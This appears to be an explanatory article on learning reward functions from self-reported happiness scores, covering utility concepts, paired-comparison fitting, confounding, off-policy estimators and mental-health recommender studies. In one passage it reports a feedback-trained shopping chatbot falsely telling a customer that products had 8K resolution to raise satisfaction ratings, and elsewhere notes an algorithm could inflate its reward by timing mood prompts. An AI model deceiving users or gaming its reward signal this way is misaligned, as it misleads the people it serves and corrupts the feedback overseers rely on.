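# Using self-reported happiness scores as a utility signal when learning a reward function

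## What it means to use a happiness score as utility

Reward learning gives a machine a goal by estimating that goal from human data, such as choices, comparisons between options, or ratings. A happiness score is any number a person gives to rate their mood, their happiness, their satisfaction with life, or how much something helped them. Engineers who fit a machine's goal to such scores treat them as utilities, meaning measures of how good each outcome was for the person.

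A phone app might suggest activities to people who feel low. Maria opens it on a Tuesday evening, alone at home and tense about work, and the app suggests a walk. Two hours later it asks her to rate how she feels from 0 to 10, and she enters a 7. The app stores the situation, the suggestion and the score. Once it has several thousand records from many users, a program fits a formula that predicts the score for each pairing of situation and activity. The app then suggests the activity with the highest predicted score for the user's situation.

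Researchers have come close to building systems that use happiness scores as utility. Ameko, Boukhechba and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions*, fitted a recommender to socially anxious people's ratings of how well they had managed their emotions. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) reports that some platforms have tried to build well-being metrics from direct user feedback, but calls optimising recommenders for long-term well-being an open challenge. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want chatbot companies to ask consenting users, days or weeks after a conversation, how things turned out, and to train on the answers where they prove valid.

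The formula in Maria's app is a reward function, a rule that gives each combination of situation and action a number that a learning system tries to maximize. For someone alone at home in the evening, it might give 6.8 to a walk and 5.1 to television. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each situation, such as "if the user is alone at home in the evening, suggest a walk". Reward learning comes before the policy, and in the app it means working out numbers like 6.8 and 5.1 from the stored scores. The app has to learn them because nobody can list in advance everything that makes an evening good for Maria. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the usual motive for reward learning, which is that people often find it difficult to write down the correct reward function by hand.

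Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person, and "good" has several senses. Calling Maria's walk good may mean that she would choose it over television, that it felt pleasant, or that she judges on reflection that it did her some good. An experience can be good in one of these senses but not in another. Anderson and colleagues give the example of an athlete who feels intense discomfort in the gym and pride at a personal record. Research on aligning AI with human values often doesn't specify which sense is meant. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers in that field and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in.

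### Decision utility and experienced utility

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, used "utility" in 1789 to mean pleasure and pain. Economists kept his usage through the nineteenth century and then gradually gave it up. Utility now means the weight an outcome carries in a person's decisions, which economists infer from people's choices and then use to explain those choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, called the modern notion decision utility and Bentham's notion experienced utility. If Maria picks the walk whenever the app offers both, but television evenings feel better while they last, then the walk has higher decision utility for her and television has higher experienced utility.

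Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters. The right one works normally, and the left one gives an electric shock when the patient removes the toast. The patient gasps and pulls back, so the shock plainly hurts. By the next morning the patient has forgotten it and is indifferent between the toasters. The toasters have equal decision utility but very different experienced utility, and no record of the patient's choices, however long, would reveal the difference.

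Economists dropped experience because they held that nobody can observe it and that nobody needs to, since rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose the options that provide them. The toasters are a counterexample to the second claim. Kahneman and colleagues answer the first by pointing out that loudness and felt warmth are as private as pleasure, yet psychologists measure both, and reported intensity rises with physical intensity in an orderly way that is similar from person to person. The same holds for the pleasure of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. This is a good argument for momentary sensations, but a weaker one for ratings of a whole evening, let alone a whole life, because there is no physical quantity to compare those ratings with.

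Kahneman and colleagues also limit their analysis to cases where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion", and the same limit applies to any reward function built on ratings. The scores cannot supply that judgement, so somebody has to decide that the app should improve how the evening felt.

A reward applies to one step, whereas a utility can cover everything that follows from it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbots that learn from feedback, defines a user's utility as a discounted sum of rewards, U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), where r is the reward for taking action a in situation s at time t, and a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards. Kahneman and colleagues also add up moments, but they give an hour of pleasure the same weight whenever it falls. Both treatments assume separability, meaning that the contribution of one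 stretch of time does not depend on what came before or after. *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev, 2023) raises philosophical problems for separability and for the equal weighting of moments. An app that scores each suggestion on its own avoids adding up rewards over time, but it ignores how the walk affects Maria's week.

### Why use ratings instead of choices

Reward functions are more traditionally learned from people's choices. Inverse reinforcement learning, a standard technique, assumes that people mostly choose what is best for them and infers the utilities that would explain their choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the basic version as P(action) ∝ exp(α × expected utility). The number α sets how reliably the person picks the best option. When α is zero the choice is random, and as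 α grows the person comes closer to always picking the best option. The formula treats every departure from the best option as a random slip.

People depart from optimal choice in systematic ways. A person may smoke every day while wishing to quit, and a model that predicts the smoking well can still be wrong about what the smoker values. Evans and colleagues study a milder temptation, in which a walker heading to a vegetarian café passes a donut store and gives in. They explain this by hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward at delay d by a factor such as 1/(1 + d). With d in days, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 (3.44 against 3.23). The person therefore makes a patient plan and abandons it when the day arrives. If the walker eats donuts two times out of three, a model without this bias infers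 a preference for donuts, while a model that includes it gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café.

False beliefs similarly make choices harder to interpret. A walker who takes a long detour may be avoiding the donut store, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it had closed. Modelling the errors can correct for them in choice data, but only if the model includes the right errors, and 0.59 is weak support for a goal that a machine will pursue. Asking the walker for a happiness score after dinner is simpler than modelling the errors behind the choice.

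Choices also depend on forecasts, and people forecast their own enjoyment badly. Kahneman and colleagues report two experiments in which people had the same food or music repeatedly for a week and could not predict whether they would come to like it more or less. Choices also reflect only the options available. If the app offers Maria television or tidying and she picks television, her choice shows how she ranks those two, but not that she would rather have seen a friend. Barnsley (2014), in *Subjective Wellbeing, Mean Reversion and Risk*, adds that most observed choices yield only an order, whereas a rating could measure how strongly a person prefers one thing to another.

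The strongest argument for ratings is that a person can give them after the outcome is known, but many systems collect them too early to get this benefit. Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots on feedback from a language model that played the customer. They set true utility at 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When the simulated customer gave feedback straight after the conversation, satisfaction ratings rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One trained chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did. When the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving feedback, ratings and true utility rose together. In a study with human participants, this hindsight method also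 improved both.

A score that a user enters as the conversation ends is thus partly a forecast. Like a choice, it can rest on a mistaken prediction, and the machine can inflate it by making overly optimistic claims. Even a well-timed score lacks one merit of a choice, because the user gives up almost nothing to enter it, while someone making a choice gives up the other options. A user who notices that low scores bring different suggestions also has a reason to misreport. Barnsley lists such strategic misreporting among the difficulties of using reported well-being.

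### Two readings of the same answer

Even if Maria's 7 is honest and she gave it at the right time, it could be evidence of how far the world matches what she wants (the preference reading) or of the quality of her mental states (the experience reading). In *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, Adler (2013) accuses much of the happiness literature of blurring the two. Adler calls the first quantity "preference utility" instead of "decision utility", partly because economists now learn what people prefer from surveys as well as from choices.

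The two readings diverge because people care about things other than their own mental states. Adler writes a person's utility function as u(M, N), where M stands for facts about the person's mental states and N for all other facts. He imagines wanting his peers to like him, and compares a world where they do with one where they laugh behind his back and he never finds out. M is the same in both worlds, so he would give the same happiness score in both, yet by his own preferences he is worse off in the second. A reward function that depends only on scores gives the two worlds equal reward, no matter how many scores are collected. That is correct on the experience reading but a serious error on the preference reading.

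The divergence also shows up in patients. Adler cites a study of people with colostomies, a surgical rerouting of the bowel, and of former patients who had regained normal bowel function. Current patients reported only slightly lower life satisfaction than former patients, and somewhat better moods. Yet they were willing, on average, to give up 16 percent of their life span to return to perfect health. Apparently they cared about a working bowel beyond its effect on how they felt. Adler grants that this is not conclusive, since they may have overestimated how much happier perfect health would make them.

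The preference reading has some merit, because most people know fairly well how healthy they are and how their friendships are going, so a high score is some sign that they have what they want. Adler still rejects it, mainly because people differ in what they want and in how they use the scale. If Phyllis rates chocolate ice cream 7 and Gina rates vanilla 7, we can't tell which flavour either of them prefers.

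Adler finds the experience reading more plausible and divides it into a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, well-being consists only of good mental states, which many philosophers reject. In the weak form, good mental states are one component of well-being among others. Adler considers the weak form the best available defence of happiness surveys, though he also objects to it. If the weak form is correct, a reward function fitted to the mood scores in Maria's app leaves out part of what is good for her, even when every score is accurate.

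Much of the evidence that happiness scores measure anything supports the experience reading. For example, Barnsley notes that people with high scores smile more often and that those around them judge them to be happier. Adler warns against using such findings to show that scores measure "utility" and then giving the scores the authority of people's preferences, because that argument uses "utility" in two different senses. An engineer would make this mistake by checking mood ratings against smiles and then claiming that an app based on those ratings gives users what they want.

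### The chain from outcome to policy

The outcome of Maria's evening shapes her experience, which she later remembers and reports in an answer. The app records the answer as a number, fits a reward function to it, and uses the resulting policy to choose its next suggestion. The method relies on an assumption at each step.

- Outcome: the app's record matches what happened, so that a score filed under "walk" follows a walk.
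- Experience: whatever makes the outcome good for Maria shows up in how she feels.
- Memory: what she recalls when the prompt arrives ranks her evenings in the order in which they felt good at the time.
- Answer: she understands the question as its designers meant it, and she answers honestly.
- Number: a 7 stands for the same amount of good whoever enters it and whenever, and the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 2 to 3.
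- Fitted reward: differences in predicted score between activities come from the activities themselves, and not from chance or from differences between the people who did them.
- Policy: the predicted scores remain a good guide after the app starts choosing activities in order to raise them.

Barnsley distinguishes three possible relations between score and utility. In the strongest, the score is a linear function of utility, so equal changes in utility produce equal changes in the score. In a weaker one, higher utility always brings a higher score, but equal changes in utility may change the score by different amounts. The weakest adds random error to the second relation, so the score ranks outcomes correctly only on average.

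Reward learning usually needs something close to the strongest version, because it averages scores. Suppose a walk always has a utility of 5, while a party has a utility of 0 or 9 with equal chance. The party averages 4.5, so the walk is better on average. Suppose also that users report a utility of 0 as 0, 5 as 4 and 9 as 10. They still rank every evening correctly, but the party's scores average 5 and the walk's average 4, so the app suggests parties. Collecting more scores reduces random error but does not correct this mistake.

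The following sections discuss each link in turn. They start with the fitted reward because the fitting procedure determines what the earlier links must provide.

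## Fitting a reward function to ratings: the procedure and a worked case

Regression is the simplest way to turn stored scores into a reward function. Each record in Maria's app has the form (s, a, y), where s is a situation, a is an action and y is the score that followed. An engineer picks a family of formulas r(s, a) and finds the one that comes closest to the scores, usually by minimising the sum of squared errors, Σ (yᵢ − r(sᵢ, aᵢ))². The fitted r(s, a) estimates the average score that people gave after action a in situation s.

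Suppose the app also records how tense the user feels, from 0 to 10. A regression might give a walk a reward of 9.8 − 0.5 × tension, and television a reward of 5.1 at any level of tension. If Maria's tension is 6, the walk gets 6.8 and the app suggests it. At a tension of 10, the walk gets only 4.8, so the app suggests television. The suggestion can change because tension has a different slope for each activity. If the slope were the same for all activities, tension would shift every prediction equally, and the app would suggest the same activity to everybody.

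### Learning from pairs

An engineer can also ignore the size of the scores and use only which of two outcomes scored higher. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, gives each outcome a utility U and sets the probability that outcome i beats outcome j at

P(i beats j) = exp(Uᵢ) / (exp(Uᵢ) + exp(Uⱼ)) = σ(Uᵢ − Uⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Equal utilities give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. If Maria's walks outscore her television evenings in three comparisons out of four, the best-fitting gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. The probabilities depend only on the gaps, so adding 10 to every utility does not change them.

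With pairs, the engineer no longer has to assume that all steps on the scale are equally large. Pairing each person's scores only with that person's other scores also avoids comparing one user's 7 with another's. The drawback is that the pairs show how often one outcome wins but not by how much. Suppose one activity scores 6 on four evenings out of five and 0 on the fifth, while another always scores 5. The steady activity has the higher average (5 against 4.8), but it loses four comparisons out of five, so the model puts its utility 1.4 lower, which is a bad mistake if the zeros are panic attacks.

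In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) used paired comparisons to train language models to predict how pleasant everyday situations are. Crowd workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, taking the viewpoint of a typical American. In one pair, someone learns that they have cancer, either on their birthday or at their wedding, and the birthday diagnosis ranks as less bad. Other workers then re-ranked the pairs, and the researchers threw out those with substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000 pairs.

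Each model took one scenario at a time as input and produced a single number, U. Training minimised −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where s₁ is the more pleasant scenario of the pair, which maximises the probability of the workers' rankings under the Bradley–Terry model. Hendrycks and colleagues decided against regression on numeric ratings, partly because utilities have no natural zero or unit, and partly because a coarse scale makes it hard to separate scenarios that are about equally good.

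Their best model put 81.9 percent of ordinary test pairs in the right order, and 67.4 percent of a deliberately harder set, where guessing would get 50 percent. The utilities were less convincing. One model gave winning $100,000 a utility of 15.2, winning $101,000 14.9 and winning $101,101 only 11.5. It also rated a half-full cup at 0.2 and a half-empty one at −1.7. A utility function can evidently order most pairs correctly and still be wrong about close alternatives, which are often what a recommender has to choose between. The workers also ranked written scenarios rather than experiences they had just had, so the utilities are based on predicted pleasure.

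### When people choose their own actions

Regression and paired comparison can both give wrong results when the people in the records chose their own actions, because people choose actions to suit the situation. Suppose an app compares two ways of coping with distress, distraction and a friend's help, over 100 evenings of mild distress and 100 of severe distress. People mostly distract themselves when the distress is mild and turn to a friend when it is severe.

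| Action | Score in mild distress | Score in severe distress | Raw average | Average if everyone did it every evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | 7 (80 evenings) | 3 (20 evenings) | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Friend's help | 8 (20 evenings) | 5 (80 evenings) | 5.6 | 6.5 |

A friend's help scores higher than distraction in both mild and severe distress, yet its raw average is lower. The raw averages mostly reflect how severe the evenings were, because people turn to friends more often when distress is severe. An app that relied on these averages would suggest distraction to everybody, the worse choice in both situations. This is confounding, because severity affects both what people do and how they feel afterwards.

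Turning the scores into pairs doesn't solve the problem. If the engineer draws one distraction evening and one help evening at random, the distraction evening has the higher score 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), because that is how often a mild distraction evening is paired with a severe help evening. The Bradley–Terry model would therefore also assign distraction the higher reward. The engineer has to compare evenings of similar severity, either by pairing them or by including severity in the regression.

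Real users may choose the other way round. *Emotion regulation fast or slow* (2025) mathematically models what it calls a robust finding that people prefer distraction when their emotions are intense and reappraisal (rethinking a situation) when their emotions are mild. Raw averages would then make distraction look worse than it is.

Daniel, Baee and colleagues (2019), in *Do I really feel better?*, found a similar pattern in two weeks of reports from 124 college students. The students were more likely to use avoidance strategies, such as distraction or suppressing their feelings, when they felt worse. They judged these less effective than strategies that engage with the problem, such as problem-solving or seeking advice. Yet by the next report, their mood had improved more after avoidance than after engagement. Daniel and colleagues suggest that people who start from a worse mood may have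 more room to improve. If so, the same confounding could bias two reward signals in opposite directions, lowering the ratings of avoidance, because people rate it at bad moments, and inflating the improvement in mood that follows.

### Estimating a policy's value from old records

To correct for confounding, the engineer estimates the average score a policy π would have received if it had made the choice in every recorded situation. This average is the policy's value, V, which has three common estimators.

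The direct estimator takes the regression r(s, a), applies it to the action that the policy would have picked in each of the n records, and averages the predictions:

V = (1/n) Σ r(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))

For the policy "always suggest distraction", a regression that includes severity predicts 7 on the 100 mild evenings and 3 on the 100 severe ones, which average to V = 5. A regression that leaves severity out predicts 6.2 on every evening, so its estimate of V is 1.2 too high.

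The inverse-propensity estimator doesn't need a model of the scores. It uses only the records in which the person happened to do what the policy would have suggested, and gives more weight to those that were unlikely. The propensity p(a | s) is the probability that a person in situation s chooses action a, and the estimator divides each score by it:

V = (1/n) Σ 1[aᵢ = π(sᵢ)] × yᵢ / p(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the person's action matches the policy's and 0 when it doesn't. People choose distraction on 80 percent of mild evenings, so each of those records counts 1.25 times. They choose it on 20 percent of severe evenings, so each of those counts five times. The estimate is (80 × 1.25 × 7 + 20 × 5 × 3) / 200 = 5, which is correct.

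The weights can become very large. If people choose a strategy only once in a hundred times, each record of it counts a hundred times, and a few ratings that are high by chance can decide the result. Analysts therefore often trim the data by dropping the records with the smallest propensities or capping their weights. Trimming makes the estimate steadier but can bias it. Weighting can't correct for an action that people never take in a given situation, because the data contain no ratings of it.

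The doubly robust estimator starts with the direct estimate and uses the weighted records to correct it:

V = (1/n) Σ { r(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) + 1[aᵢ = π(sᵢ)] × (yᵢ − r(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / p(aᵢ | sᵢ) }

The faulty regression predicts 6.2 for every distraction evening, which is 0.8 too low on mild evenings and 3.2 too high on severe ones. The weighted correction is (80 × 1.25 × 0.8 − 20 × 5 × 3.2) / 200 = −1.2, which brings 6.2 down to the correct 5. If the regression is right but the propensities are wrong, the regression's errors average zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate is still right. The estimate is therefore correct as long as at least one of the two models is correct.

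All three estimators fail if the app never recorded severity. Distraction then appears to have a propensity of 0.5 on every evening, and the inverse-propensity estimate is 6.2, the same as the raw average. Collecting more records without severity reduces the variance of this estimate but does not remove its bias.

Shen, Dunn and Zavlanos (2022), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, study this problem for an emotion-regulation app that learns from the records of an expert, such as a clinician, who knew things about the patients that the records leave out. They point out that the action with the best record can then be the worst one. They calculate a lower and an upper limit for each action instead of a single estimate. Suppose people used distraction with a good outcome on 30 percent of evenings and a bad outcome on 20 percent. If everyone had used it every evening,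 the share of good outcomes would be between 30 and 80 percent. The range is 50 points wide because people did something else on half the evenings, and the records don't show how distraction would have worked then. For a strategy that people use 5 percent of the time, the range is 95 points wide, which is almost useless. Shen and colleagues narrow the limits by assuming that the engineer knows how common each hidden situation is, and then have the app experiment with the actions that the limits don't rule out.

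### A recommender for socially anxious people

Ameko and colleagues used these estimators on ratings from 114 socially anxious people to learn which emotion-regulation strategy to recommend in which situation. These strategies are things people do to change how they feel. A phone app prompted the participants up to six times a day for five weeks. They reported which strategies they had tried and rated how effective their efforts had been from 0 to 10.

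The researchers treated this as a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which a system sees a situation, picks one action and observes only that action's reward. They learned and evaluated policies offline, using only existing records, so nobody in the study received a recommendation from the finished system.

The study produced 12,742 records. The researchers dropped the 7,617 (60 percent) in which the participant hadn't tried any strategy. After further exclusions they kept 4,627 records, or about 41 per person. When a participant had used several strategies at once, the researchers split the record into one row per strategy, which gave 6,259 rows. Finally, they converted each rating to a reward of 1 if it was above the grand mean (the average of all ratings from all participants) and 0 if it was below.

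Converting ratings to 0 or 1 makes the policy maximise the chance of a rating above the grand mean instead of the average rating. Suppose the grand mean is 6. A strategy that always gets a 7 earns a reward of 1 every time, while one that gets a 10 half the time and a 5 otherwise averages 0.5, although its average rating is higher (7.5 against 7). Because the cut-off is the same for everyone, a participant who rates generously also supplies mostly 1s whatever they do.

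Dropping the records without a strategy means the policy can never recommend doing nothing, and the data can't show whether people would sometimes have felt better that way. The omission is understandable, since a person who made no effort can't rate how well it worked. The ratings also come only from moments when people decided to do something about their feelings, so applying the policy at other moments assumes that the strategies would work equally well then.

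Splitting the records is harder to defend, because it gives the full score to every strategy the participant used. Suppose talking to a friend scores 8, with or without breathing exercises, and breathing exercises alone score 4. If three quarters of the breathing records also involve a friend, breathing exercises average 7. A system using the reward function would then recommend them to people who have no friend at hand. Splitting also adds rows without adding ratings, so an analysis that treats the 6,259 rows as independent ratings will overstate how certain its results are.

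The method makes other assumptions. Like Maria's app, a contextual bandit ignores an action's later effects. The estimators also require the recorded context to include everything that affects both the choice of strategy and the rating. Phone sensors and short questionnaires can capture where people are and whom they are with, but probably not everything that was worrying them. The records are accurate only if people correctly report what they did.

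The learned policy had an estimated value of 11.48, compared with 8.25 for the participants' own choices and 8.24 for strategies picked at random. With the strictest trimming, its advantage was no longer significant, so the result depends on how much weight the analysis gives to unlikely choices. The advantage may still be real, because strict trimming removes information as well as noise.

The reported values are odd. When every reward is 0 or 1, a policy's value is a success rate and can't exceed 1. Small samples can push an inverse-propensity estimate above 1 by chance, but that doesn't explain the figure for the participants' own choices, because that value is the share of ratings above the mean and needs no weighting. Ameko and colleagues do not explain the scale, and two of their printed formulas leave out the usual sum over the actions of the policy under evaluation.

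One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that the calculation divided rewards by propensities and then averaged only over the matching rows, without rescaling. With 19 strategies and a little under half of the ratings above the mean, this would give a figure of about 8. It would also give the participants' own choices and random choices nearly the same value, even if people chose well, and it would favour policies that recommend rarely used strategies. Either way, 11.48 is not a success rate, and the ratio of 11.48 to 8.25 doesn't show that the policy would help people 39 percent more often.

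One of the strongest predictors of effectiveness was how convenient the participant found the prompt, which depends on the moment of asking rather than the strategy. Perhaps people give lower ratings when a prompt interrupts them, or inconvenient moments are also stressful ones, when strategies work less well. If convenience shifts the ratings of all strategies equally, their ranking stays the same. But a system that also chose when to send prompts could raise its scores by asking at convenient moments, without helping anyone more.

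### From old records to trials

*Building an emotion regulation recommender algorithm for socially anxious individuals* (Beltzer, Ameko and colleagues, 2022) reports a follow-up study of the same size and schedule. The questionnaire listed 19 strategies, too many to compare reliably, so the researchers tried two ways of reducing the number. The context-based policy was not the best when they grouped the strategies into categories from an earlier meta-analysis. When they instead kept the ten most common strategies separate, it beat random recommendations, the participants' own choices and a policy that always recommended reappraisal.

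Beltzer and colleagues conclude that grouping strategies may hide differences between them. This is plausible because distraction by a film and distraction by work may suit different situations. But it also means that the analysts' choice of grouping decided whether personalisation appeared to work. The evaluation was again offline, and the team left testing with real users to future research.

Other work also relied on existing data. Ameko's doctoral dissertation, *Computational Methods for Personalizing Mobile Health Interventions* (2021), used data from earlier studies of college students to develop policies for subgroups of users. *Empathic Responding for Digital Interpersonal Emotion Regulation via Content Recommendation* (2024) applied contextual bandits to Reddit data, with strategies such as distraction and relaxation as the actions, and estimated the rewards offline.

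Some systems used in daily life choose strategies without a fitted reward function. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people a chatbot companion for two weeks. The chatbot selects a strategy based on how intense the emotion is, how controllable the situation is, and when the event happens. Participants reported their emotions before and after the guidance in 1,093 sessions. The earlier reports provide the kind of information that the distress example lacks when the app doesn't record severity, so data like these would suit a later attempt to fit a reward function.

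The closest thing to a real test is a trial of StayWell, a 60-day text-messaging programme for people with symptoms of depression and anxiety. Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups and analysed data from 1,121 adults (*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, 2025). Everyone received a daily text asking "What is your mood right now from 1 to 9?". One group received only this text, reminders and feedback on their answers. A second group also received tips, such as advice to break a task into smaller steps, with the type of tip and the time of day picked at random. For the third group, an algorithm picked both.

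The algorithm used the mood rating as its reward. Every morning it updated a separate linear regression for each person, using information such as the day of the week, the person's average mood over the past week and the previous messages. It then tried to pick the type of tip and the time that would bring the highest rating. Unlike the recommender for socially anxious people, it could also learn to send someone no tip.

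The main outcomes were scores on standard symptom questionnaires, which the algorithm did not optimise. Depression scores fell by 3.14 points in the group with the algorithm, 2.50 in the group with random tips and 2.66 in the group without tips. These differences were not significant (p = 0.23), and the differences in anxiety narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). Among people with mild depression, the algorithm did better than random tips by 1.18 points, but this came from an exploratory analysis of several subgroups. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that monitoring mood daily may itself help, which would explain why all three groups improved.

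They also suspect that the algorithm had too little data, since it learned about each person only from that person's own ratings. Seven options (six types of tip and no tip) and three times of day make 21 combinations, so sixty days give fewer than three ratings per combination, even if the person answers every prompt. Pooling ratings across people would give the algorithm more data, but different people's scores would have to mean roughly the same thing.

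The random tips make it possible to check how much there was to learn. The researchers set the probabilities, so they knew every propensity exactly, and a person's distress could not influence which tip they received. In *Personalizing digital mental health*, Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 373 people from that group. On average, no type of tip raised mood by more than 0.06 points on the nine-point scale compared with no tip, and none of the effects was significant. *The effect of cognitive behavioral therapy text messages on mood* covers two earlier trials of the programme, with 303 and 266 adults, and also reports no significant difference in mood between types of message.

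These effects are far too small to detect from one person's ratings. In 60 days, each of the seven options gets about nine ratings. Even if the person's mood varied from day to day with a standard deviation of only 1 point, the average of nine ratings would have a standard error of 0.33, about six times the largest average effect. A regression on such data would mostly fit noise. Some people may respond more strongly than average. Figueroa and colleagues found that two types of tip raised mood when people in poor or fair health received them in the morning, but the researchers tested many combinations, so this result needs confirming.

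The time of day had a larger average effect than any tip. Mood ratings were 0.086 points higher when the message went out between 3 and 6 p.m., and Figueroa and colleagues attribute this to the time itself, not to the tips working better then. Since the mood question always came three hours after the tip, an algorithm that chooses when to send the tip also chooses when to ask for the rating. It can get a higher reward by moving the question to the evening, when people report better moods anyway. To prevent this, an engineer could compare each rating only with ratings from the same time of day, or ask the mood question at a time the algorithm does not control.

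## Choosing the question: what different happiness scores measure

The StayWell algorithm learned from ratings of mood, while the recommender for socially anxious people learned from ratings of how well an effort had worked. The choice matters because different questions can rank the same options differently. Maria's app could ask her any of these on the morning after a walk:

- Life satisfaction: "How satisfied are you with your life?"
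- Current mood: "How happy are you right now?"
- Satisfaction with one thing: "How satisfied are you with yesterday evening?"
- Perceived help: "Did the walk help?"

Suppose Maria spent the walk on the phone to her sister, settling an old argument, and then slept badly. She rates her mood a 4, the evening an 8, and her life a 7, the same as last month, and says the walk helped a great deal. A reward function fitted to mood would count the walk as a failure, one fitted to perceived help would count it as a success, and one fitted to life satisfaction would assign it almost no value.

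### What respondents have in mind

Researchers often assume that they know what people think about when they answer a happiness question. Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, asked the respondents. They treat an answer as a weighted sum,

score = Σ δₜ λₖ uₖₜ,

where uₖₜ is how well person k is doing in period t, δₜ is the weight on that period, and λₖ is the weight on that person. If the score measures only how the respondent's own life is going at present, every other period and every other person should have a weight of zero.

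In the first survey (2014), 3,040 American adults each answered one of eight questions on a scale from 0 to 10, then moved sliders to show what had counted in their answer. In the second (2022), 1,497 people answered five questions and divided 100 points among periods of time and another 100 among groups of people. They were instructed to count only what they took the question to be about. For example, someone who rated the past week by comparing it with last year should put all the points on the past week.

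The time span respondents considered depended heavily on the question's wording. For "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?", they put 88 percent of the weight on the past week. For life satisfaction, and for the general question "Taking all things together, how happy would you say you are?", they put only about half the weight on the past week. Most of the rest went to the preceding months and years, and 11 to 14 percent went to the future.

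Life satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how one evening went. If half the weight falls on the past week and is spread evenly over seven days, each day carries about 7 percent of the total weight. A day that is 2 points better then raises the score by 0.14. Maria can only enter whole numbers, so most improvements of this size would not change the score she enters.

Respondents also considered other people when they answered happiness questions. They put 72 percent of the weight on themselves for life satisfaction, 77 percent for general happiness and 82 percent for happiness yesterday, with most of the rest on their families. When the question was about the well-being of "you and your family", the weight on themselves fell to 40 percent. An app that adds up life satisfaction scores therefore counts people with large families more than once, because their relatives' answers also reflect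 their well-being.

Mood ratings also respond to other people's fortunes. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* reports that players' momentary happiness rose with their partner's winnings as well as their own, although their own winnings explained about three times as much of the variation. A player who feels happier because a partner won is still reporting only their own mood. Including this effect is double counting only if the engineer wanted to leave out concern for others.

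In the first survey, the areas of life with the most weight were income and financial security, family relationships, physical health, mental health and security about the future. The weights hardly differed between the standard questions, except that people answering about life satisfaction gave income more weight than mental health, while those answering about happiness weighted the two equally. People gave purpose and personal values unusually high weight when asked whether their life was meaningful, which suggests that asking about one thing directs attention to it.

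Groups of people also read the same question differently. When asked about general happiness, respondents aged 18 to 35 put 12 percentage points more weight on the past week than those over 55. An app might wrongly conclude that evening activities raise happiness more among its younger users, when they are answering about a shorter period. The gap was only 3 points for happiness yesterday, so naming a period makes different people's answers easier to compare.

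These results rely on people knowing how they arrived at an answer. In the first survey they typically answered in under 13 seconds, and they may have made up a plausible account afterwards. But the weights shifted with the wording in sensible ways, and the weights on areas of life resembled those that some of the same researchers had inferred from hypothetical choices in an earlier study. The differences between questions are probably more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

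Respondents would not think to report some of the things that influence their answers. *Utility and Happiness* (Kimball and Willis, 2023) describes a 1988 experiment in which students rated their life satisfaction and said how often they went on dates. The correlation between the two answers was 0.1 when the life satisfaction question came first and 0.7 when the dating question came first. One experiment can't show how large such effects usually are, but an app that asks about both Maria's evening and her life should ask about her life first.

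### How expectations enter momentary happiness

A question about current mood doesn't require people to sum up their whole lives, but mood responds strongly to surprise. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues measured this with small gambles in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014). In each of 150 rounds, 26 people chose between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three rounds, they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment.

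The participants started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but they were no happier at the end than at the beginning. Their happiness went up and down a good deal in between, and the researchers modelled it as

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over the rounds j up to the current round t. CR is the certain reward, if the person took it. EV is the expected value of the gamble, if the person chose to gamble, and RPE is the reward prediction error, the gamble's outcome minus its expected value. The forgetting factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes older rounds count for less. It averaged 0.61, so £1 won five rounds ago had 8 percent of the effect of £1 won just now. On average, the model explained 47 percent of the variation in a person's ratings.

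*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) gives the fitted weights as 0.52 for certain rewards, 0.35 for expected value and 0.8 for prediction error, with happiness in standardised units. Suppose someone has an equal chance of winning £2 or nothing, and wins nothing. The expected value was £1 and the prediction error is −£1, so happiness changes by 0.35 − 0.8 = −0.45. If the gamble was instead between losing £2 and losing nothing, and the person loses nothing, happiness changes by +0.45.

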